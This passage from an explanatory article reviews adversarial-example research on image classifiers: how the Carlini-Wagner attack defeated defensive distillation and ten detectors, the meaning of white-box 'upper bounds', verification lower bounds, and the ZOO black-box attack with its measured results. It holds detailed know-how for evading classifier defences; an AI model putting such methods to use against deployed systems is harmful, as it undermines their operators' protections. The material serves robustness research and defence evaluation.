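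They tested the defence with a saliency-map attack on 100 images from each dataset, with all nine wrong labels as targets and a limit of 112 changed values. At $T = 100$, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and it hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images. It also shrank the gradients almost to zero. The average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

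The tiny gradients came mostly from numerical rounding. To express probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at $T = 100$, a network has to produce logits of 400, 200 and 100. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, these logits give the second class a probability of about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero for the second and third classes and exactly 1 for the first. The slope of a probability with respect to its own logit is $F_i(1 - F_i)$, which is zero when $F_i$ is 0 or 1. An attack that backpropagates from the probabilities therefore has no direction to move in. Carlini and Wagner tested this on real networks and found that the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

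Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the boundary between classes and the adversarial examples stay where they were. The Carlini-Wagner attack can still find these examples because its objective uses the gap between two logits. That gap and its gradient become 100 times larger, and the search for $c$ compensates by finding a value 100 times smaller.

A distilled network isn't an exactly scaled copy of the original, since it has had its own training, so the distortions do differ somewhat. Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at $T = 100$ with the same architecture as Papernot and colleagues. Their attack succeeded on every image:

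| Average L2 distortion | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, random target | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds "almost no value". On CIFAR-10 the distortion nearly doubled, but it started very low and reached only 0.60. Spread evenly over the image, that is a change of less than three brightness levels out of 255.

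Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the average distortion that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature made the older attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further from the original images.

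This result was decisive against distillation, but it was weaker evidence that Carlini-Wagner is a uniquely strong attack. A month earlier, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) had broken the defence on MNIST with a repaired saliency-map attack. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax to restore the gradients, and made two smaller changes. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed an average of 36.4 pixels. On an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and changed an average of 45, so the distilled network was, if anything, easier to attack. L-BFGS also works on distilled networks when it uses the logit-based objective.

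Using logits isn't enough, though. The original saliency-map attack used them and also fails on distilled networks. It gives equal weight to changes in every logit, so it may reject a pixel that helps the target class because the same pixel also raises the logit of a class the network has no chance of predicting. The Carlini-Wagner objective compares the target only with its strongest competitor. Carlini and Wagner say that distillation makes the older attack's problem worse by enlarging the logits. This can't be the full explanation, because multiplying every logit by the same number would leave that attack's choice of pixels unchanged. They also say they can't explain why the fast gradient sign method still fails after the same division by $T$.

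In their last test, Carlini and Wagner generated high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on a distilled one, so they didn't need the distilled network's gradients. The success rate reached 100% at $\kappa = 40$, whereas $\kappa = 20$ had been enough between two ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up from Papernot's group, accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant. Akhtar and Mian class distillation as an example of gradient masking.

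### Ten ways to detect an attack

By 2017 many researchers had stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used their L2 attack throughout because they considered it "superior to other published attacks". They first ran it with no knowledge of the detector, then adapted it to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. These are some of the results, with the distortion on an undefended network given first in the last column:

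| Detector | Attack unaware of the detector | Distortion when the attack is adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (MNIST) | 98.5% detected | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Second network that reads inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| 3×3 blur before classifying (MNIST) | 80% no longer misclassified | no increase |
| Comparison with training images (MNIST) | detected | 2.05 → 3.81 |
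| Random switching-off of units, or dropout (MNIST) | 75% detected | 2.05 → 3.68 |

Several detectors had seemed effective only because their inventors tested them on weak attacks. One detector, which uses the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack, but did far worse against Carlini-Wagner, even when the attack was not designed to evade it.

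Other detectors depended on a quirk of the data. One relied on adversarial digits varying in directions where clean digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of MNIST images, which are nearly always black in clean digits and slightly grey in attacked ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. The comparison with training images, which uses values inside the network, also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical of their new class than the original image did of its own.

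The table also shows that the standard attack did not evade every detector. On MNIST, the extra-class detector caught nearly all of its examples. Beating the detectors usually required a new function for the attack to minimise, and finding one took some skill.

To attack a detector that is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function with one extra class. The logit for this class is the classifier's largest logit multiplied by one plus the detector's output, which is positive when the detector flags the input as adversarial. If the largest logit is 10 and the detector's output is 0.2, the extra class has a logit of 12, so the combined function predicts it. If the output is −0.2, the extra class has a logit of only 8, and the function predicts the classifier's top class instead. An attack that makes the combined function predict the target label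 has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. The attack succeeded on every image against the detector it was designed for.

The same approach failed against the dropout detector, which runs the network 30 times with different units switched off and rejects images whose predictions vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. It measures variation in probabilities instead of logits, so no value of $c$ worked well. Carlini and Wagner then combined the objectives for several fixed random versions of the network and attacked them all at once, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took a distortion of 1.1, about five times the usual amount, though they say the changes were still invisible. They call dropout the only one of the ten detectors they didn't completely break.

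The attack's reputation for beating defences therefore rests more on an expert's ability to adapt the method than on the program with its default settings. Anyone who runs the released code unchanged on a defended network may be using a much weaker attack than the one in these experiments.

### Cost and reception

Carlini and Wagner estimated that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones for L2 and L∞, and about 10 times slower than the iterative gradient sign attack. They gave no exact times because they had optimised some of the programs much more than others. They thought speed mattered little to a real attacker, since no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

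Carlini (2022) is more critical in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*. Carlini thinks the original paper was right to base its attacks on gradient descent when others were designing elaborate heuristics, which may fool an undefended network but are very hard to adapt to a defended one. However, Carlini calls the attack "too complicated". Adam, the long runs, the search for $c$ and the tanh substitution each improved results by something like 5%, and together they made the attack slow and hard to understand. Carlini says plain gradient descent would have been good enough, and that projected gradient descent, a simpler attack from a later paper, deserved to become the standard choice.

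The essay also says that the paper nearly went to a workshop because the attack seemed too simple to be impressive. The authors sent it to a larger European security conference, whose reviewers found "no real insights" in it and rejected it. It appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. According to Carlini, it was the sixth most cited paper from any computer security conference by August 2022, mostly because of luck and good timing. By June 2025 it was first in Konrad Rieck's ranking *Influential Security Papers*, with 11,403 citations. A longer version of the list, *Top-100 Security Papers*, ranks the distillation paper 13th, with 4,190.

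(Carlini and Wagner never named their attack. At Berkeley they called it "the optimization attack", and Carlini now regrets not choosing a proper name.)

### From a test for defences to a yardstick for attacks

Carlini and Wagner suggested that "before placing any faith in a new possible defense", its designers should at least check that it can resist their attacks. They also asked designers to show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network don't transfer to the defended one. A defence that fails either test is broken, but one that passes both may still fall to another attack, as distillation did after surviving the saliency-map attack.

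Carlini and Wagner advised defenders to concentrate on L2, arguing that a defence that stops their L2 attack will also stop their L0 and L∞ attacks. This is plausible for the L0 attack, which runs the L2 attack at every step, but less obvious for the L∞ attack, which minimises a different function.

Later advice put more weight on adapting the attack to the defence. Carlini's guide *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* refers readers to the 2016 paper for ways to do this, and warns against comparing one defence's score under fixed attacks with another's under adapted ones. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and other specialists call it "extremely difficult" to evaluate defences correctly. The co-authors included Papernot, who had led the work on distillation, and Brendel and Rauber, who had developed a decision-based attack.

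People who designed new attacks used Carlini-Wagner as a baseline for distortion. Its code was public, and it gave them a distortion to compare with their own for every image in the three datasets that most of them already used. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for their score-based attack as early as 2017. Carlini-Wagner had been a minimum test for defences, and it now also became the upper limit of what anyone expected from a black-box attack.

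## What "upper bound" means, and why white-box strength is used as one

People who design black-box attacks have explicitly used Carlini-Wagner as a limit. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, ran it beside two attacks that use only the network's output label, and said they included it to "indicate the best performance we can possibly achieve". They reasoned that attacking a network is much easier with its weights than without them. That is true, but it doesn't show that Carlini-Wagner makes the best possible use of the weights.

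"Upper bound" can mean any of three claims here:

- The distortion of any successful attack is an upper bound on the minimum distortion for that image. This is certain.
- The best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best possible black-box attack. This is true almost by definition.
- No black-box attack can do better than Carlini-Wagner. This is a claim about one algorithm, and it needs evidence.

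The bounds also limit the size of the change in opposite directions, because a stronger attack finds a smaller change. Suppose Carlini-Wagner finds a change of 1.20 for some image. The minimum distortion is then 1.20 or less. Treating the same result as an upper bound on the strength of black-box attacks would mean that no black-box attack can find a change smaller than 1.20.

### Upper bounds on robustness

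Carlini and Wagner use "upper bound" only for a network's robustness, which they say can be evaluated by proving a lower bound or by constructing attacks that demonstrate an upper bound. One adversarial example is enough for an upper bound. If an image at distance 1.20 gets a wrong label, the nearest adversarial example is at most 1.20 away. Anyone can confirm the wrong label with a single query, whether the attacker found the image with gradients or by luck.

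The same reasoning works for a whole test set. Suppose an attack needs distortions of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6 on five images that the classifier normally gets right. With a limit of 1.0 it succeeds on three of them, so robust accuracy at that limit is at most 40%. If the minimum distortion for the fourth image is really 0.95, a better attack could lower that bound to 20%, but no attack could raise it.

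An upper bound can be correct but tell us very little. Replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat will usually change the label, but we learn very little about the classifier from the distance between the two pictures. Carlini and Wagner warn that the bound may not be useful if the attacks behind it are weak and often fail. For example, the designers of defensive distillation took the saliency-map attack's low success rate as evidence that their networks were hardly vulnerable, but that rate was only a lower bound on how often the networks were vulnerable.

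An attack's result also doesn't show how loose the bound is. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running many attacks on each image and keeping the smallest change any of them finds, called the attack frontier. The frontier is at least as tight as the bound from any single attack in the pool, but it depends on which attacks are included and how many queries each one gets, so it is still only an upper bound on the minimum change.

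### Why having the weights can't hurt

The case for Carlini-Wagner as a limit on black-box attacks has three premises:

1. A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and run any black-box attack.
2. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as good as the best black-box attack.
3. Carlini-Wagner is close to the best white-box attack.

The first premise came up in a dispute over Sabre, a defence that filters images before classifying them. Its designers had not tested it with gradient-free attacks and said such attacks were outside their threat model, which covered only white-box attackers. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, replied that an attacker with gradients "can just throw away the gradient and only look at the loss". A white-box attacker has the network, so they can run it on any input that a gradient-free attack needs to query.

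Ignoring the gradient makes sense when a model has no useful one, as with gradient-boosted decision trees. These classify an image through a series of yes-or-no tests on its pixel values, so their output changes in jumps, and Carlini-Wagner can't attack them even when the attacker knows every test in every tree. An attacker with full access can still run a label-only attack, which needs no gradient. Cheng, Le and colleagues ran theirs on a tree-based MNIST classifier that was 98.09% accurate, and reached an average distortion of 0.55 with about 32,000 queries per image.

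The second premise follows from the first. Let $B$ be the set of all black-box attacks, $W$ the set of all white-box attacks, and $D(a)$ the average distortion that attack $a$ needs on some set of images. Every attack in $B$ is also available to the white-box attacker, so $B$ is part of $W$ and

$$\min_{a \in W} D(a) \le \min_{a \in B} D(a)$$

Adding options to a list can't raise its smallest entry. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes the same point by calling the black-box threat model a "strict subset" of the white-box one, and concludes that white-box attacks "should perform better". This is a reasonable expectation, but the inequality compares only the best attack in each set, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular attack from $W$ will beat one from $B$. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues more cautiously says that gradient-free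 attacks should "almost always" do worse than gradient-based ones.

With no limit on queries, the two sides of the inequality would be equal. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, so the number of possible images is finite. An attacker could submit them in order of distance from the original until the label changed, and would find the minimum distance from labels alone. This would take far longer than the age of the universe, but it shows that having the weights makes adversarial examples easier to find without changing how close they are to the original.

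### What has to be the same

The second premise holds only if both attackers face the same task and the white-box attacker has at least the same resources. Published comparisons can break this condition in several ways:

- The goals may differ. For an untargeted black-box attack, the right comparison is Carlini-Wagner's figure for the easiest target, not for a random one.
- The norms may differ. The L2 distortion of an attack designed for L∞ is no limit for an attack that minimises L2.
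- The valid inputs may differ. An online service that accepts ordinary image files restricts the attacker to whole brightness levels, whereas the released Carlini-Wagner code returns continuous values. That favours Carlini-Wagner. A black-box attack that let pixel values go below 0 or above 1 would have an unfair advantage of its own.
- The black-box attacker may have extra material, such as pictures of the target class or substitute models trained on similar data. A white-box attacker who wants to run the same attack needs these too.
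- The white-box attacker may have a smaller budget. Someone who can afford 1,000 passes through the network can't run an attack that takes 100,000 queries.

Differences in the attacker's extra resources have also distorted comparisons between black-box attacks. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones designed for attackers who knew less. When they gave one of the older attacks access to substitute models, the newer paper's claim that its attack was better no longer held.

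Budgets are often impossible to compare from the published figures. Cheng, Le and colleagues list up to 260,797 queries per image for the black-box attacks on ImageNet, but only a dash for Carlini-Wagner. They say they searched for the best constant $c$ for each image, but their tables don't show how many passes through the network this took.

White-box access also has to cover the whole system. If a service resizes or filters each image before classifying it, an attacker who queries the service sees the effect of that step, and someone who has the network's weights but doesn't know about the step may do worse. In their guide, Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to give attacks access to the full defence.

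### From the best white-box attack to Carlini-Wagner

The first two premises are about everything that a person with the weights could do, including running black-box attacks. Carlini-Wagner is only one of those options. It may stop in a local minimum, and it doesn't include a check for whether a black-box attack would do better, so showing that it is close to the best white-box attack takes measurements. Carlini and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for L2, but they say that there is "no universally strongest attack", because each attack relies on assumptions about the model and may do much worse on a model that doesn't fit them.

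Still, there were reasons to choose Carlini-Wagner as the limit. Chen and colleagues considered it one of the strongest white-box attacks and adopted its formulation when they designed ZOO, their score-based attack. ZOO queries the model to estimate the gradient that Carlini-Wagner computes exactly, so it is natural to expect Carlini-Wagner to do better. This isn't guaranteed, though, because an error in the estimated gradient could send the descent to a different part of the boundary, which might be nearer to the original input.

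The link is weaker for attacks that work differently. Many label-only attacks start from an image that already has a wrong label and move towards the original, whereas Carlini-Wagner starts from the original and moves out. The two can end at different points on the boundary, and the one Carlini-Wagner reaches need not be closer to the original.

Suppose these are the results for one image:

| | Distortion | Above the minimum |
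|---|---|---|
| Minimum distortion | 1.00 | – |
| Black-box attack | 1.10 | 10% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.20 | 20% |

These results are consistent, because both attacks found changes larger than the minimum. The best white-box attack is still at least as good as the best black-box one, because anyone with the weights could also have run the black-box attack and found the change of 1.10, or perhaps a smaller one. The only false claim is that Carlini-Wagner marks the limit for black-box attacks. Real results can show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports an average distortion of 0.13 for its label-only attack and 0.25 for Carlini-Wagner.

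In practice, the minimum in the first row of the table is unknown. A researcher would see only 1.10 and 1.20, and could conclude that the minimum is at most 1.10. Someone who was sure that Carlini-Wagner was the limit might instead look for a mistake in the black-box experiment, or decide that the black-box attack must be practically perfect. If the black-box attack had found 1.25, it would seem nearly perfect because it was only 4% worse than Carlini-Wagner, but it would still be 25% above the minimum.

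Averages can hide such cases. On a second image, Carlini-Wagner might find 1.00 and the black-box attack 1.30. Carlini-Wagner would then have the better average, 1.10 against 1.20, even though it did worse on the first image. Taking the better result for each image gives an average of 1.05, lower than either attack achieves alone. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to compare attacks image by image.

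### Lower bounds from verification

No number of failed attacks can show that an image has no adversarial example within a given distance. That requires a proof that covers every possible change up to that size. *CNN-Cert* (2018), a method for producing such proofs, calls the distance a certified lower bound. The minimum distortion lies between the two kinds of bound:

$$\text{certified lower bound} \;\le\; \text{minimum distortion} \;\le\; \text{distortion found by any attack}$$

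For small networks, a program called a verifier can narrow this range almost to a point. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a verifier called Reluplex, which works on networks built from ReLU units. It translates the network and a distance limit into a system of constraints, then tries to prove that no image within that distance gets the label the attacker wants. It either finds a proof or returns a counterexample, which is itself an adversarial example. They started with zero as the lower bound and the distortion from a Carlini-Wagner attack as the upper bound, then repeatedly tested the midpoint. With the distances from the example above, the search would begin like this:

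| Distance tested | Result | Range left for the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | proof | 0.60 to 1.20 |
| 0.90 | proof | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| 1.05 | counterexample | 0.90 to 1.05 |
| 0.975 | proof | 0.975 to 1.05 |

Eleven tests are enough to narrow the range to less than 0.001, the precision that Carlini, Katz and colleagues used. For practical purposes, this gives both the minimum and the amount by which the Carlini-Wagner result exceeded it.

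Finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Carlini, Katz and colleagues used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, but many searches still ran out of time. On the ordinary network, 38 of 90 finished for the L∞ norm and only 6 of 90 for L1, which adds the absolute sizes of all the changes. The program originally handled only L∞. They extended it to L1 by writing absolute values in terms of ReLU units, but did not test L2.

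Faster verifiers simplify the problem by replacing each unit in the network with looser constraints. Their proofs are valid, but they also have to rule out outputs that the real network could never produce, so the distance they certify is smaller than it could be. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared these certified lower bounds with upper bounds from projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, on ten MNIST images in L∞. The lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times smaller for networks trained to be easier to certify.

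A gap like this doesn't show whether the attack's bound, the verifier's bound, or both are loose. If an attack finds a change of 0.15 and a verifier certifies 0.05, the minimum could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15.

A certified lower bound is the kind of limit people have wanted Carlini-Wagner to provide. It holds for every attack, including ones not yet invented, whether or not the attacker has the weights. In the earlier example, a certificate for every distance below 1.20 would have ruled out the black-box attack's 1.10 in advance. But a certificate covers only the images someone has run the verifier on. Carlini and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing for other images, which are the ones a deployed classifier will receive.

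### Why assume that the attacker has the weights?

Kerckhoffs' principle, from an 1883 essay on cryptography, gives security researchers a reason to assume that attackers have full access. It holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, because that knowledge tends to get out. Cryptographers publish their algorithms but keep their keys secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning and say that a defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Adding the same random numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the numbers by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

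A network's weights don't make a good key either. Replacing them means retraining the network, and adversarial examples computed for the old network may still work on the new one, since they often transfer between models. An attacker can also use queries alone to learn about a model's architecture or parameters, which NIST lists as an attack called model extraction.

Assuming full access also simplifies the defender's work by letting them concentrate on the strongest attacker. A classifier that resists every white-box attack at some distortion limit also resists every black-box attack at that limit, though the reverse doesn't follow. But surviving Carlini-Wagner doesn't prove that a classifier resists every white-box attack, so the defender's argument has the same gap as the black-box attack designer's.

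Worst-case testing is useful even where nobody is attacking, because random tests can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A test on a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A deliberate search, like the one an attacker would run, has a much better chance of finding it.

The objection to using white-box strength as an upper bound is that it credits attackers with abilities they rarely have. NIST says white-box attacks operate under "very strong assumptions" and calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. Even a black-box attacker may have to stop early because the service limits or charges for queries, or because thousands of near-identical images would look suspicious.

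The objection is strongest for systems that detect network intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that a real intruder can't access a deployed detector's gradients or query it. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an intruder can't adjust them independently like pixels. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports a broader version of their view, "Real attackers don't compute gradients", which came from a collaboration between industry and academia. The lack of known cases is weak evidence about attackers who were never caught, but it suggests that the most resource-intensive defences may be protecting against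 attacks that seldom happen.

Carlini and Wagner call the assumption of full access "conservative and realistic", because an attacker can train a substitute model and transfer attacks from it. "Conservative" is easier to defend than "realistic", because transfer attacks are generally weaker than direct ones. Cheng, Le and colleagues cite work in which attacking a substitute usually led to much larger distortion and a low success rate. A better justification for assuming full access is that it isn't meant to predict what attackers will have. Overestimating the attacker is safe when testing what a system can withstand, though it can be wasteful when deciding how much to spend on defending it.

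The objection matters much less for someone testing a new black-box attack. The researcher has the test network and can run both attacks on it, even if no real attacker could obtain the white-box result. The difference between the two results measures how much more distortion the black-box attack adds than one good attack that uses the weights. It doesn't measure how dangerous either attack is to a deployed system, where a limit of 1,000 queries may protect a classifier that Carlini-Wagner defeats with an invisible change.

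## Black-box attacks that read confidence scores, measured against Carlini-Wagner

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is nearly a Carlini-Wagner attack without access to the model's weights. Chen and colleagues kept the Carlini-Wagner objective, which adds the squared distortion to $c$ times a penalty for missing the wanted label, and estimated its gradient from the model's confidence scores. If ZOO does worse than Carlini-Wagner, most of the difference should come from estimating the gradient, so comparing the two is a good test of what an attacker loses without the weights. Because they share an objective, the comparison is of little use for judging how good the Carlini-Wagner attack itself is.

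### Recovering the logit gap from probabilities

The Carlini-Wagner penalty compares logits, but a score-based attacker sees only probabilities. Taking logarithms gets round this. By the softmax formula,

$$\log F(x)_i = Z(x)_i - \log \sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts one class's value from another's. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, whose natural logarithms are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. The gaps between these are 2 and 1, the same as between the logits. ZOO's penalty for a target label $t$ is

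$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} \log F(x')_i - \log F(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

This equals the Carlini-Wagner penalty on every image, provided the attacker gets every probability to enough digits. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) uses the same cancellation in a different attack. Chen and colleagues justify the logarithm differently. A well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and they found the logarithm essential for reducing that class's dominance. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that penalties based on raw probabilities often failed.

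The equality no longer holds when the computer rounds a probability to zero, as it does for many images on a network with defensive distillation. ZOO treats the logarithm of zero as minus infinity, so the gap becomes infinite and the attacker can't measure its slope.

### One pixel value at a time

ZOO estimates the slope for pixel value $i$ from two queries, one on each side of its current value:

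$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position $i$, and Chen and colleagues set $h$ to 0.0001. In the two-pixel image from earlier, the margin is $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.8$ and starts at 1.0. Raising the first pixel by 0.0001 gives 1.0003, and lowering it gives 0.9997. The difference, 0.0006, divided by 0.0002 is 3, the exact slope. On a curved function, the estimate's error shrinks with the square of $h$.

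Such a small $h$ requires better access than many services offer. One brightness level in an ordinary image file is about 0.0039, or 39 times $h$, so saving the query in that format would erase the change. The scores must also be precise enough to show differences of a few ten-thousandths. Chen and colleagues ran the networks on their own machines, where neither limit applied.

Estimating every slope before each step would take too many queries, so ZOO uses stochastic coordinate descent. It picks 128 pixel values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes, changes only those values, and then picks another 128. Each pixel value has its own Adam state, which consists of running averages of its past slopes and a count of its updates.

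Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to estimate how far to move. One extra query on the unchanged image is enough to estimate the curvature for every pixel value:

$$\hat{h}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - 2f(x) + f(x - h e_i)}{h^2}$$

Where this is zero or negative, the attack takes an ordinary gradient step instead.

They kept the tanh substitution for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, they clipped the pixel values after each step instead, because the substitution gives black pixels very small gradients, which were lost to rounding error.

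### Results on small images

Chen and colleagues used the same network designs as Carlini and Wagner and tried up to nine values of $c$ for each attack. The untargeted tests used 200 images. The targeted tests used 100 images with all nine wrong labels, or 900 attacks. Each cell gives the average distortion and the success rate:

| | Carlini-Wagner | ZOO with Adam | ZOO with Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
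| MNIST, untargeted | 1.481 (100%) | 1.496 (100%) | 1.515 (100%) |
| MNIST, targeted | 2.007 (100%) | 1.987 (98.9%) | 2.057 (98.9%) |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.180 (100%) | 0.200 (100%) | 0.236 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.380 (100%) | 0.399 (96.8%) | 0.542 (97.0%) |

ZOO with Adam needed 1% more distortion than Carlini-Wagner on untargeted MNIST and 11% more on untargeted CIFAR-10. The choice of optimiser could matter more than the lack of access to gradients. On targeted CIFAR-10, ZOO needed 5% more distortion than Carlini-Wagner with Adam and 43% more with Newton's method.

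However, Chen and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner baseline for only 1,000 iterations per value of $c$, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000. Its MNIST averages of 1.48 (untargeted) and 2.01 (targeted) are well above the original paper's 1.36 (easiest target) and 1.76 (random target). The shorter run is probably only part of the reason, since Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 iterations. The test images also differed, and Carlini and Wagner found the easiest target by attacking all nine wrong labels, while an untargeted attack runs only once. ZOO's untargeted result is about 1% worse than Chen and colleagues' baseline, but about 10% worse than the original 1.36.

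ZOO had a handicap too, because it updated only some of the pixel values in each iteration, while Carlini-Wagner updates all of them. On MNIST, ZOO changed 128 of the 784 pixels in each of 3,000 iterations per value of $c$, so the average pixel got about 490 updates. On CIFAR-10, it ran for 1,000 iterations and the average pixel value got about 42 updates. The lower number of updates may explain why the gap was wider on CIFAR-10.

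For small images, the results support Chen and colleagues' main claim that a score-based attack can produce changes about as small as Carlini-Wagner's. They are much weaker evidence that Carlini-Wagner is close to the minimum distortion, because ZOO follows an estimate of the same gradient from the same starting point and so tends to stop in the same local minima.

ZOO was also slower than Carlini-Wagner. An untargeted attack took 1.38 minutes with ZOO and 0.48 with Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, and 3.43 minutes and 0.20 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues put ZOO's query count at about 1.5 million per MNIST image and 510,000 per CIFAR-10 image.

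### Averages that leave out failures

On targeted MNIST, the average distortions of ZOO (1.987) and Carlini-Wagner (2.007) are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of attacks. ZOO failed in 10 of its 900 attacks, and a failed attack has no distortion to include in the average, so ZOO's average covers 890 attacks and Carlini-Wagner's covers all 900.

Suppose an attack needs a distortion of 1.98 on each of 99 images and 5.0 on one difficult image, for an average of 2.01. A second attack that matches it on the 99 images but fails on the difficult one has an average of 1.98, which looks better only because the average leaves out the failed image.

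The same thing could explain all of ZOO's lead. If the two attacks had tied on the 890 cases where ZOO succeeded, Carlini-Wagner's overall average of 2.007 would imply an average of about 3.75 on the other ten. That is plausible for the hardest image and target pairs, since Carlini and Wagner's average for the hardest target was already 2.60. The published averages aren't detailed enough to show whether this happened.

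On targeted CIFAR-10, ZOO failed in about 29 of 900 attacks. If those failures were also hard cases, the 5% gap in the table understates the true gap. A fairer comparison would average only the cases where both attacks succeeded, or use the median and count each failure as larger than any success. In the example above, the median is 1.98 for both attacks.

### ImageNet and the smaller search space

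An input to Inception v3 has too many values for ZOO to search one by one. Chen and colleagues therefore used ZOO to find a 32×32 colour perturbation, which has 3,072 values, and enlarged it to 299×299 by bilinear interpolation. They stopped each attack after 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes. They also fixed $c$ at 10, because searching for the best value would have taken too long.

Each attack could therefore use

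$$1{,}500 \times 128 \times 2 = 384{,}000 \text{ queries}$$

This is fewer than one full gradient would take, but at Clarifai's price it would still cost about 920 dollars per image.

| Untargeted, Inception v3 | Success rate | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.373 |
| ZOO | 88.9% | 1.199 |

ZOO's average distortion is 3.2 times as high as Carlini-Wagner's, and it leaves out the 11% of images on which the attack failed. The changes were still hard to see. A distortion of 1.199 spread evenly over the image would change each pixel value by about 0.6 of one brightness level.

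The missing gradient is only one cause of this gap. ZOO also had only a short run, and Chen and colleagues expected more iterations to increase its success rate and reduce its distortion. In addition, it could make only smooth changes, because enlarging a 32×32 pattern doesn't allow neighbouring pixels to change independently. Even with exact gradients, the smallest successful smooth change can't be smaller than the smallest successful change of any kind, and may be much larger. Running Carlini-Wagner in the 32×32 space would measure how much of the gap comes from this restriction.

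The ZOO paper also described a more elaborate method for difficult images and demonstrated it on one photograph of a bagel, for which the untargeted attack had failed. The target was "grand piano", which the network gave a probability of 0.0006%. ZOO started in the 32×32 space, moved to 64×64 after 2,000 iterations and to 128×128 after 10,000. In the larger spaces it mostly chose pixels from regions it had already changed a lot, since these were probably the ones that mattered. It first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and had reduced the distortion to 3.43 by iteration 20,000. It failed without the gradual enlargement, and took about 2,200 more iterations to succeed without the preference for important regions.

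### Attacking a substitute instead

Before ZOO, the usual black-box method was a transfer attack from a substitute network. Chen and colleagues tested this too. They gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, which helps the attacker, and trained it from 150 images plus additional ones generated from them. They then attacked it with Carlini-Wagner and with the fast gradient sign method:

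| | Carlini-Wagner on the substitute | Fast gradient sign on the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 33.3%, distortion 3.61 | 40.6% |
| MNIST, targeted | 26.7%, distortion 5.27 | 7.5% |
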